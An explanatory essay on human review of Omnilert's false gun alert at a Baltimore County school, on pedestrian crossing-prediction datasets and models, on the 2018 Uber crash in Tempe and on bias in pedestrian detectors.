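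Principals and other staff receive the alerts too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). If the safety staff cancel an alert, nobody is supposed to act on it.

These checks usually work. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the incident, found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same detections, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 needed police attention, and the system would be unusable without people to dismiss the rest.

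### From the alert to the handcuffs

The district published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school-safety official from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
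| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished his crisps and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police pulled up. In a later lawsuit, the students alleged that six police cars had arrived by 7:21, two minutes before the official time for the first. According to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026), they also alleged that many officers had drawn their guns and that police forced all four students to the ground, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

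The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the school grounds. According to the complaint, she sent the resource officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police department.

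The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people received the original alert, ten of them in the police department. A police official had also helped to cancel it, but the officers who drove to the school apparently did not know it had been canceled.

### An object and a threat

The software classified the object Allen was holding but did not infer what he meant to do with it. It gave a 90% probability that the object was a firearm, according to the complaint. The inspector general found that the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the bag. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

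People added the idea of a threatening intention to the alert. The first officer was responding to what the district described as a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", but the software had not flagged anyone as suspicious, and its estimate left room for doubt about the weapon. It is reasonable to fear the worst about a gun in a student's hand at a school, whatever the student intends. But as the alert passed from one person to the next, both the doubt and the fact that three officials had already resolved it were lost.

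Allen and his three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether racial bias had played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses objects and ignores race and gender. But as with pose skeletons, software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group, and detecting this requires comparing false alerts between groups. Davis also doubted that the principal would have contacted the police about white students, and testing the software cannot show whether he was right.

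### How reviewers make mistakes

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can affect even experts. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Reviewing security video is a very different task, but it also involves judging an ambiguous image alongside a machine's output.

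At Kenwood, the three officials rejected the system's alert, while Omnilert's monitoring staff and the principal passed it on. Automation bias may explain why they forwarded it, but so may caution, since they could expect others to catch a false alert and might be responsible for a death if they dismissed a real gun.

The opposite problem is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after many false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms while they worked on a task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were real, so they ignored most alarms when most were false. If reviewers in Baltimore County behaved this way, they would ignore nearly every alert,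 including one about a real gun. But they have less reason to ignore alerts, because they can check each one against the video.

Even a reviewer who examines every image carefully may miss a rare object. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

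Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore make them less likely to accept a false alert but more likely to dismiss a real one. A district that counts only false alarms will not notice the increase in dismissed real alerts.

WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers doubting the alert, and one of them told the students that "AI is not the best", according to the complaint. These doubts also came too late to help the students. Officers who have heard that someone is armed have good reason to draw their guns before they find out whether it is true, so any useful review has to happen before they arrive.

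### The cost of a missed gun

A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more guns. If the Kenwood alert scored 90%, a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude every real gun that scored 90% or lower.

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old shot two fellow students at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one, and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert's software, which raised no alert before the shooting. The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. The one in the cafeteria, where the shooting happened, pointed at another part of the room. The company said the same camera later detected guns drawn by police officers, which it regards as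 proof that the software worked.

Omnilert says the software had no picture of the gun, in which case no threshold would have helped. Under the district's account, a lower threshold might have helped if the gun was visible at a distance. A wounded student is suing Omnilert, arguing that it failed to adequately disclose the system's limits, including those on distance and camera placement.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, mainly because attackers usually keep the gun hidden until shortly before they fire (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). This objection is strong in a case like Antioch, but weaker when someone approaches a building with a rifle in plain view. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a detection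 system in one district identified six real firearms. The software can therefore find guns, but that count does not include the ones it missed.

### The replies, the inquiry and the lawsuit

Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent, told a local broadcaster that the programme "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to examine. Omnilert told Fox News that its system combines AI with human verification before any escalation. These statements are a fair defence of the detector, which nobody expects to be perfect, and of the officials who cancelled the alert. They are less convincing as a defence of the notifications, which are part of the same system and made the cancellation easy to miss.

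The inspector general also found that the district's procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats. Investigators heard that principals had received training in person before the system went live, but could not confirm this because they received no attendance records. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

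A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. Officers searched the school while staff moved students elsewhere, but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

On 17 November 2026 Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They allege that the police searched them unlawfully and that Omnilert was negligent. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, they want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the software until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert, the police and the school district declined to comment on the case.

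The complaint says that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. The inspector general's finding was narrower. It concerned alerts that did not require the police, and those could still have been triggered by a replica gun or another object worth checking.

*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) describes the case as a test of the promises that such companies make to schools. Omnilert could argue that its responsibility ended when officials cancelled the alert, but the students could reply that the design of its notifications helped the alert reach the police anyway.

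### Better arrangements for review

The strongest lesson from Kenwood concerns who can act on an alert. Suppose that each of 15 recipients independently has a 1% chance of wrongly sending a false alert to the police. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

The real risk per person must be far lower, since the district received thousands of alerts and sent the police to very few. But the total risk still rises with every recipient who can call the police alone. Shortening the list of recipients would reduce that risk, but would also make it more likely that everyone overlooks a real gun. A better solution is for anyone with doubts to contact the safety staff, who then decide. The district now tells administrators to do this. It will work only if someone always answers, and the principal said she had tried to contact safety staff that evening.

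Reviewers need the video, not just an enlarged frame, and may judge it better without the software's probability. A figure of 90% suggests that nine in ten such alerts show a real gun, but fewer than one in 100 past alerts required the police. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the advice. Reviewers of gun alerts always know that the software has flagged something, so the benefit may be smaller for them.

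A cancellation should replace the original alert on every screen, including in links already opened or forwarded, and it has to reach police officers who are on their way. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, long enough for a dispatcher to call the safety staff and turn the cars around. The dispatcher should make that call while the officers are driving, because if the gun is real, people could die while officers wait for an answer.

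The district could test the whole chain with staged alerts, some showing replica guns and others harmless objects. Airport security already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. The test would measure how many guns the reviewers miss and how many false alerts they pass on. If the police took part, the district could also check whether a cancellation reaches a patrol car.

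## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

A self-driving car has a second or two to act on its conclusion about a pedestrian, and nobody checks that conclusion first, whereas the officials at Kenwood had time to check an alarm. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so estimating what someone beside the road will do before they do it gives it much more room to react.

### The task

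In the standard test, software receives 16 frames (about half a second) of video from a camera in a car and predicts whether one marked pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. Researchers usually call this "crossing intention prediction", but they score the prediction by whether the person crossed.

Li, Zhong and Müller (2025), in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*, sort the inputs into four groups:

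- the pedestrian's position in each frame
- their behaviour, such as walking, looking at the car, nodding or gesturing
- the surroundings, such as traffic lights, crosswalks and the number of lanes
- the car's own speed

Other systems add a pose skeleton or work directly from the image. Li, Zhong and Müller's model was 90% accurate on one dataset but 75% accurate when given only position, so the other inputs matter. However, its information about behaviour and surroundings came from labels that people had added to the footage. A car would have to recognise a nod or a glance by itself, and would probably do worse.

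### What the datasets record

Most research on the task uses two collections of dashcam video. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, 2017) used JAAD to show that adding information about the surroundings improves predictions based on the pedestrian's appearance. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of daytime video from Toronto, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians and the car's measured speed.

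The JAAD dataset labels pedestrians by whether they crossed. If a man at the kerb lets the car pass and then crosses behind it, he is labelled "not crossing", although he may have meant to cross all along.

*PIE* records the same thing, but also what other people thought the pedestrian wanted. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) write that labelling people's actual intentions would have meant interviewing them on the street. Instead, they showed each clip to 5 people in a laboratory and 10 online and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" More than 700 people took part, and the online viewers all lived in Canada or the United States.

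The viewers judged that 1,410 pedestrians wanted to cross. Of these, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Only two other pedestrians crossed. Used to predict crossing, the viewers' judgements would therefore have a recall above 99% but a precision of only 36%. Many of the 898 may have wanted to cross, as the viewers judged, but waited because a car was coming.

The viewers' ratings were also very consistent, but this shows only that they interpreted the clips the same way. If all 15 thought that a man waiting for a lift wanted to cross, the label would still be wrong. Bus stops near crossings and people looking at their phones did confuse them. The model that Rasouli and colleagues trained to reproduce these judgements was right 79% of the time. About 77% of the pedestrians in the whole dataset had the label "wants to cross", so always giving that answer might have done almost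 as well.

### Trained classifiers

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes one of the most accurate classifiers trained for this task. The model first forecasts the pedestrian's position and the car's speed over the next two seconds. It then draws the past and predicted positions onto the image and works out where the pedestrian is in relation to the road, the pavement, vehicles and other people. A final stage combines this information to predict whether the pedestrian will cross. On PIE, the model reached 93% accuracy, with 86% precision and 88% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. The highest PIE accuracy that Li, Zhong and Müller list is 94%.

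Scores on JAAD depend heavily on which pedestrians are in the test. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes the two versions that researchers use. The smaller one consists mainly of people who are crossing or about to cross, and the full one adds about 2,100 people who are away from the road and do not cross. Li, Zhong and Müller's model scored 93% on the full version but only 74% on the smaller one, because it is easy to predict that someone far from the road will stay off it. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 91% on the full version and 74% on the smaller one. A car most needs to make correct predictions about people near the kerb, and the newer model was no more accurate for them.

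### Multimodal models

A general multimodal model can attempt this prediction without being trained on examples of it. In July 2025, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro continuous half-second clips from the smaller version of JAAD. They told the model that it was an autonomous vehicle, listed what to consider, and asked it to predict in one word what the pedestrian would do one second later. With a box drawn around the pedestrian and a description of the car's speed, the model was right 73% of the time. Earlier tests, which gave GPT-4V separate still frames, had reached 55% to 57%.

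The 73% is less impressive than it looks. If *A* is accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, the share of clips that show a crossing is

*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

Zambare and colleagues report 96% precision and 69% recall for Gemini's "crossing" answers. Their results imply that the pedestrian crossed in about 80% of the clips, so answering "crossing" every time would have scored about 80%, more than Gemini did. Gemini did extract some information from the clips, since its "crossing" answers were right more often than they would have been if it had given that answer every time. But it missed nearly one in three of the people who crossed, which is a more dangerous error for a car than predicting a crossing that doesn't happen.

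The paper also prints Gemini's explanation that a pedestrian will cross because they "have already initiated the action". In that example the model recognised a crossing under way, which is easier than predicting one.

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, studied how the prompt affects a model's predictions. They had ChatGPT rewrite prompts over 40 rounds, tested each version with GPT-4V on 365 clips, and kept the best. A simple question about whether the pedestrian intended to cross gave 54% accuracy. Asking the model to look at posture and body orientation raised this to 62%, and adding a sentence on how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72%. Words that directed the model to what it could see, such as "posture" and "movement", helped, while words that referred to the pedestrian's mind, such as "desire", "tendency"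 and "feel", made the answers worse.

With the best prompts, GPT-4V scored 81% on PIE, while the best trained model in the same comparison scored 91%. GPT-4V also had the easier task, because it had to predict only about half a second ahead. On a third dataset, of busy junctions, it scored 74% and the trained model 73%, but the test had only 94 clips, so the difference is about one clip.

In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that models scored 57% to 63% before training on the task and 78% to 79% afterwards. The videos came from a virtual-reality experiment and showed the street from the pedestrian's point of view, so they are a poor guide to what a car's camera can reveal.

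The table compares these results with the score for always guessing the more common outcome. For JAAD, that score has to be estimated from published precision, recall and accuracy.

| System | Footage | Accuracy | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi, trained classifier | PIE | 93% | about 72% |
| Azarmi and colleagues, GPT-4V | PIE | 81% | about 72% |
| Li, Zhong and Müller, trained classifier | JAAD, full | 93% | about 80% |
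| Li, Zhong and Müller, trained classifier | JAAD, smaller | 74% | about 62% |
| Zambare and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | JAAD, smaller (own selection) | 73% | about 80% |
| Li, Su and colleagues, best untrained model | Virtual reality | 63% | 57% |

Trained classifiers clearly outperform Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4V on footage similar to their training data. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap.

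### The car's speed as a clue

Information about the car's speed helps nearly every system. It raised Gemini's accuracy from 64% to 73%. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) trained a multimodal model with a prompt that listed seven clues, including gaze, traffic lights and other people crossing. Leaving out the speed hurt performance far more than leaving out any other clue, and a prompt that mentioned only the speed worked about as well as the full list.

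Using a car's speed to predict whether a pedestrian will cross is a problem because human drivers were in control when the footage was recorded. Drivers slow down when they see someone about to cross, so a falling speed partly reflects the driver's own prediction. A self-driving car has no human driver to supply this clue. It might treat its own steady speed as evidence that a man at the kerb will stay there, and then maintain its speed because of that prediction. Tests on recorded drives can't expose this error because the software never controls the car.

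### What one second is worth

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a man walking at 1.4 m/s steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead. Assume that the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². With speed *v*, response time *t* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres.

If the car responds only when the man steps into the road, it hits him at about 32 km/h. If it predicts one second earlier that he will step out, while he is still 1.4 metres from the kerb, it has another 13.9 metres to brake and stops about 8 metres short of him. It could instead brake much more gently and still stop in time.

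Slow software uses up some of this gain. Landry and Akhloufi's model takes about 0.2 seconds to run on a consumer graphics card, during which the car travels 2.7 metres. Detecting and tracking the pedestrian takes additional time. When Li, Su and colleagues asked a multimodal model to reason step by step, it took two to four seconds to answer, and its accuracy did not improve.

The drawback of predicting early is needless braking. Suppose the car passes 1,000 people near the kerb, 20 of whom step out in front of it. With the 88% recall and 5% false-positive rate from PIE, it would brake for about 18 people who step out and 49 who do not. It would fail to predict the other two or three and would have to brake once they were in the road.

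Whether 49 needless slowdowns are too many depends on how bad each error is. If a missed crossing is *C* times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a crossing is above

1 / (1 + *C*).

If missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow down whenever the probability that the pedestrian will cross is at least 1%. Accuracy weights both errors equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so the most accurate model is not necessarily the safest.

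Still, it makes more sense for a car to match its response to the risk, because one that braked hard at every 1% risk would barely move in a busy street, and other vehicles might run into it. Under the same assumptions, a car that has already slowed gently to 30 km/h can stop in about 9 metres, less than half the distance it needs at 50 km/h.

Vinkestijn and You argue that cars need predictions two to four seconds ahead, because a surprised driver takes 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Predicting further ahead is harder. Their best system's accuracy on the PIE dataset fell from 87% at one second to 81% at four seconds. Always answering "not crossing" would have scored 73%.

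### Forecasting a path instead

A car can also forecast where the pedestrian will be at each moment, without using a yes-or-no classifier. A trajectory forecaster may produce several possible paths, each with a probability, and the car can check whether any likely path crosses its own. Waymo's published research on predicting road users' movements mostly takes this approach. But companies reveal little about the software in their cars, so research papers do not establish what those cars run.

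Trajectory forecasts don't infer what a person wants, but they can also mislead. Rasouli and colleagues give the example of someone at a bus stop who steps onto the road to look for the bus, from which a model might wrongly forecast a crossing. They found that adding judgements of intention like the viewers' improved their trajectory forecasts. The two approaches also overlap, since Landry and Akhloufi's classifier forecasts a path before it produces a classification.

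### Yielding without a theory of the person's mind

It can be reasonable for a car to slow down for a pedestrian who might step into the road, whatever his reason, whereas a theft alarm is justified only if a customer intends to steal. Slowing down also doesn't imply any wrongdoing by the pedestrian.

A confident prediction that someone will *not* cross is more troubling. In PIE, 898 people seemed to want to cross but did not, and some of them may have stayed on the pavement because the driver did not stop. A car that gives way only to people it predicts will cross would favour those who walk out boldly, and would leave cautious people waiting. At a crosswalk where pedestrians have priority, the car should give way to someone waiting, even if it correctly predicts that they would let it pass.

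### Transfer between countries

Road habits differ between places, so a model can learn local customs as if they were general facts about people. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, compared 60 people in each country who crossed the same virtual street. Where there was no zebra crossing, the Japanese participants waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 for the Germans, and tended to cross in larger gaps between cars.

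Predictions of whether people would use a zebra crossing transferred well between the two countries. The model was right about 94% of the time in the country where it was trained and about 91% in the other. Predictions of people's paths transferred less well. For Japanese participants, the average error was 0.67 metres with a model trained in Japan and 0.95 metres with one trained in Germany. For those who crossed straight over without using the zebra crossing, the error doubled from about 0.7 to 1.4 metres, enough to put someone in the wrong part of a lane. Training on data from both countries reduced the errors, but a company would have to collect such data before introducing its cars in a new country.

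Differences may be larger where traffic rules are weakly enforced. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), which introduces a dataset for unstructured traffic, notes that JAAD and PIE come from orderly streets with signals and crosswalks. It reports that drivers rarely yield where enforcement is weak, even at crosswalks. A pedestrian there may have to walk into moving traffic to cross at all, and training video from Toronto contains few examples of this.

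Models also tend to do poorly on footage from datasets they were not trained on. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) found this for the leading models of the time, and Vinkestijn and You found the same in 2026. Vinkestijn and You measured how often a model gives a random person who crosses a higher score than a random person who does not, where guessing gives 50%. Three classifiers trained only on PIE scored 69% to 87% on PIE at three and four seconds, but only 44% to 56% on JAAD. Their multimodal model, also trained only on PIE, scored 57% to 63% on JAAD. That is a modest advantage, and the JAAD test at four seconds had only 59 examples.

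The two datasets also differ in their cameras, weather and choice of pedestrians, so these results do not isolate the effect of road culture. For safety, the cause matters less than the fact that a score from one city is a poor guide to how a car will perform in another. A company should therefore test its predictions locally before relying on them.

### People whom the usual clues do not fit

Gaze is a useful clue on average. In PIE, four seconds before the event, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, against 37% of those who did not cross. But more than a quarter of the people who crossed did not have their head turned to the road at that point. A blind person may listen for traffic without turning towards it, and a model trained to associate crossing with looking at the car could wrongly predict that they will stay on the pavement.

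Pose can mislead too. A wheelchair user does not shift their weight onto one leg before moving off, and someone with a walking frame may lean forward all the time. Children move and react differently from adults, and a child running at 3 m/s is three metres from the kerb one second before reaching it, twice as far away as the walking man.

A car has to detect these people before it can predict whether they will cross, and researchers have also measured detection gaps by age and skin tone. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera systems for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, warns that software may miss wheelchair users because they are low in the picture, or confuse them with small vehicles. The review adds that few studies deal with people who use mobility aids, partly because labelled footage of them is scarce.

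A model with an overall accuracy of 93% could still fail seriously for such small groups. PIE includes labels for pedestrians' age, so researchers could already report recall separately for children and older people. To do the same for blind people and wheelchair users, they would first need more footage, preferably of volunteers who can also say when they meant to cross. Until researchers report those figures, a car that detects a white cane, a wheelchair or a child near the kerb should slow down even if its model predicts that the person will stay there.

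## Pedestrians that automated cars misjudged

A wrong prediction about whether a pedestrian will cross hurts no one in a test on recorded video, but it is dangerous when software controls the car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

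### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. It drove itself along a mapped test route while an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the software's output at each moment. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

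| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
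| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The car had been travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, and hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. It had slowed only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

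### A failure to predict

Uber's software predicted an object's path by combining its likely goal with its earlier positions. The software based the goal on the object's label, so it usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road.

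The label "other" caused a further problem because the software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It therefore ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

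A person on foot at the site was unusual but foreseeable. Signs prohibited crossing there, and the nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. But a brick path on the central reservation looked like a walkway, and a count three months later found 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in one day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

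The Herzberg crash was mainly a failure of prediction, because the sensors worked and the car tracked her until the crash. Her successive positions led towards the car's lane, so the software could have predicted her path without identifying her correctly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Assuming a half-second response, it could have stopped in about 52 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

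### The brakes and the safety driver

When the software finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or look for another path, while the employee could take over. The software did not warn the employee that the delay had begun, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

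After the delay, the software could brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber has since removed this restriction.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

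That left Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, as the only safeguard. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Vasquez told investigators that the distraction was the tablet used to report problems with the car, but phone records showed that a television programme had been streaming. Police had concluded that it was an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

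### Who was responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch both the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

The agency also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It said Arizona had contributed by not overseeing the testing sufficiently, and Herzberg by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not decide legal liability.

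The NTSB's choice of probable cause is defensible, but Uber had more power to prevent the crash. The company knew that its system was unfinished and would make mistakes, but it relied on Vasquez alone to stay alert on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing camera. After the crash, it brought back the second employee, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

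### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg, but a car's software may also miss a pedestrian. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured whether software misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others. They ran eight pedestrian detectors, which draw a box around each person in an image, on 8,311 street images from four collections. Four of the detectors were built to find only pedestrians, and the other four find many kinds of object.

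The images came with labels for 20,115 people as adults or children, 16,070 as male or female, and 3,513 as having light or dark skin. Two annotators judged age and sex from people's appearance, and the skin-tone labels came from one of the existing collections. The researchers then compared miss rates, the share of people in each group whom a detector failed to find. These are the averages in the first version of the paper:

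| Group | Miss rate | Comparison group | Miss rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 46.6% | Adults | 26.9% | 19.7 points |
| Dark skin | 38.6% | Light skin | 31.1% | 7.5 points |
| Women and girls | 24.3% | Men and boys | 23.2% | 1.1 points (not significant) |

Li and colleagues first named the paper after the skin-tone gap it reported. The revised version, renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found no significant average gap by skin tone or sex, but it still found a gap of 20.1 points between children and adults.

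The first version's figures on skin tone called for caution because two of the eight detectors produced nearly all of the reported bias. YOLOX and RetinaNet, both general detectors, each missed 39% of people with dark skin but only 8% and 11%, respectively, of those with light skin. The average gap across the other six was 0.2 percentage points. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed slightly fewer people with dark skin than with light skin.

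The numbers of images and labels did not change between the versions. The four detectors built for pedestrians also missed children at the same rates as before, but the rates for all four general detectors fell, so the researchers had probably changed how they ran or scored the general detectors. They have since replaced the original 7.5-point gap.

In the revision, four of the eight detectors still showed a significant difference between skin tones at medium image contrast, so it does not prove that every detector treats skin tones equally. Across all eight, some differences favoured lighter skin and others darker skin, and they nearly cancelled out. Only 789 of the labelled people had dark skin, and all of them came from one collection.

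### Children and darkness

The evidence about children is much stronger, because all eight detectors missed them significantly more often than adults in both versions. In the revised results, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults on average, probably because children occupy fewer pixels and the detectors tended to miss small figures.

A more accurate detector does not necessarily close the gap between children and adults. Two of the best detectors in the revised study, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed about 5% of adults but 26% to 27% of children. That gap was about as large in percentage points as the average across detectors, and these two were about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would barely notice the gap, because the images contained 591 children and 19,524 adults.

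The researchers also repeated the test with fewer adults, and the gap remained, so the mix of people in the test images did not cause it. The test does not show whether training the detectors on more images of children would narrow the gap.

In the first version of the paper, the average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. The night figures for children are uncertain because they rest on only about 70 children, and the revision changed the results of half the detectors. At night, the detectors missed 40% of women and girls and 37% of men and boys. The revised paper still found that detectors missed women and girls more often at night, although the overall averages no longer differed significantly.

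### From a missed image to a missed person

These miss rates are for single images from one camera, whereas a self-driving car receives many images a second, so they do not show that a car would fail to notice one child in four. If a detector missed a child in 26% of images and each miss were independent, it would miss the same child in five consecutive images about once in 800 times. But the misses are related, because a child who is too small or too dark to detect in one image is likely to be so in the next.

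Missing a child in one image is more likely to delay detection than to prevent it, because the child appears larger as the car approaches. Even a short delay leaves less room to brake. The test also left out the hardest cases by including only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so it would have excluded a child half hidden behind a parked car.

Lidar and radar should help most in the dark, because neither needs daylight. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. These sensors may not remove the gap in detection between children and adults, because a smaller body also reflects fewer laser pulses. Earlier detection is also not enough by itself, since the Tempe car kept changing how it classified Herzberg after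 detecting her.

Li and colleagues did not test how often detectors miss wheelchair users, because disability is hard to label reliably in pictures taken from a car. A company could include wheelchair users by repeating the test on its own recordings, with and without lidar. It should measure how far away the car is when it first detects each person, since that distance determines whether it can stop in time.

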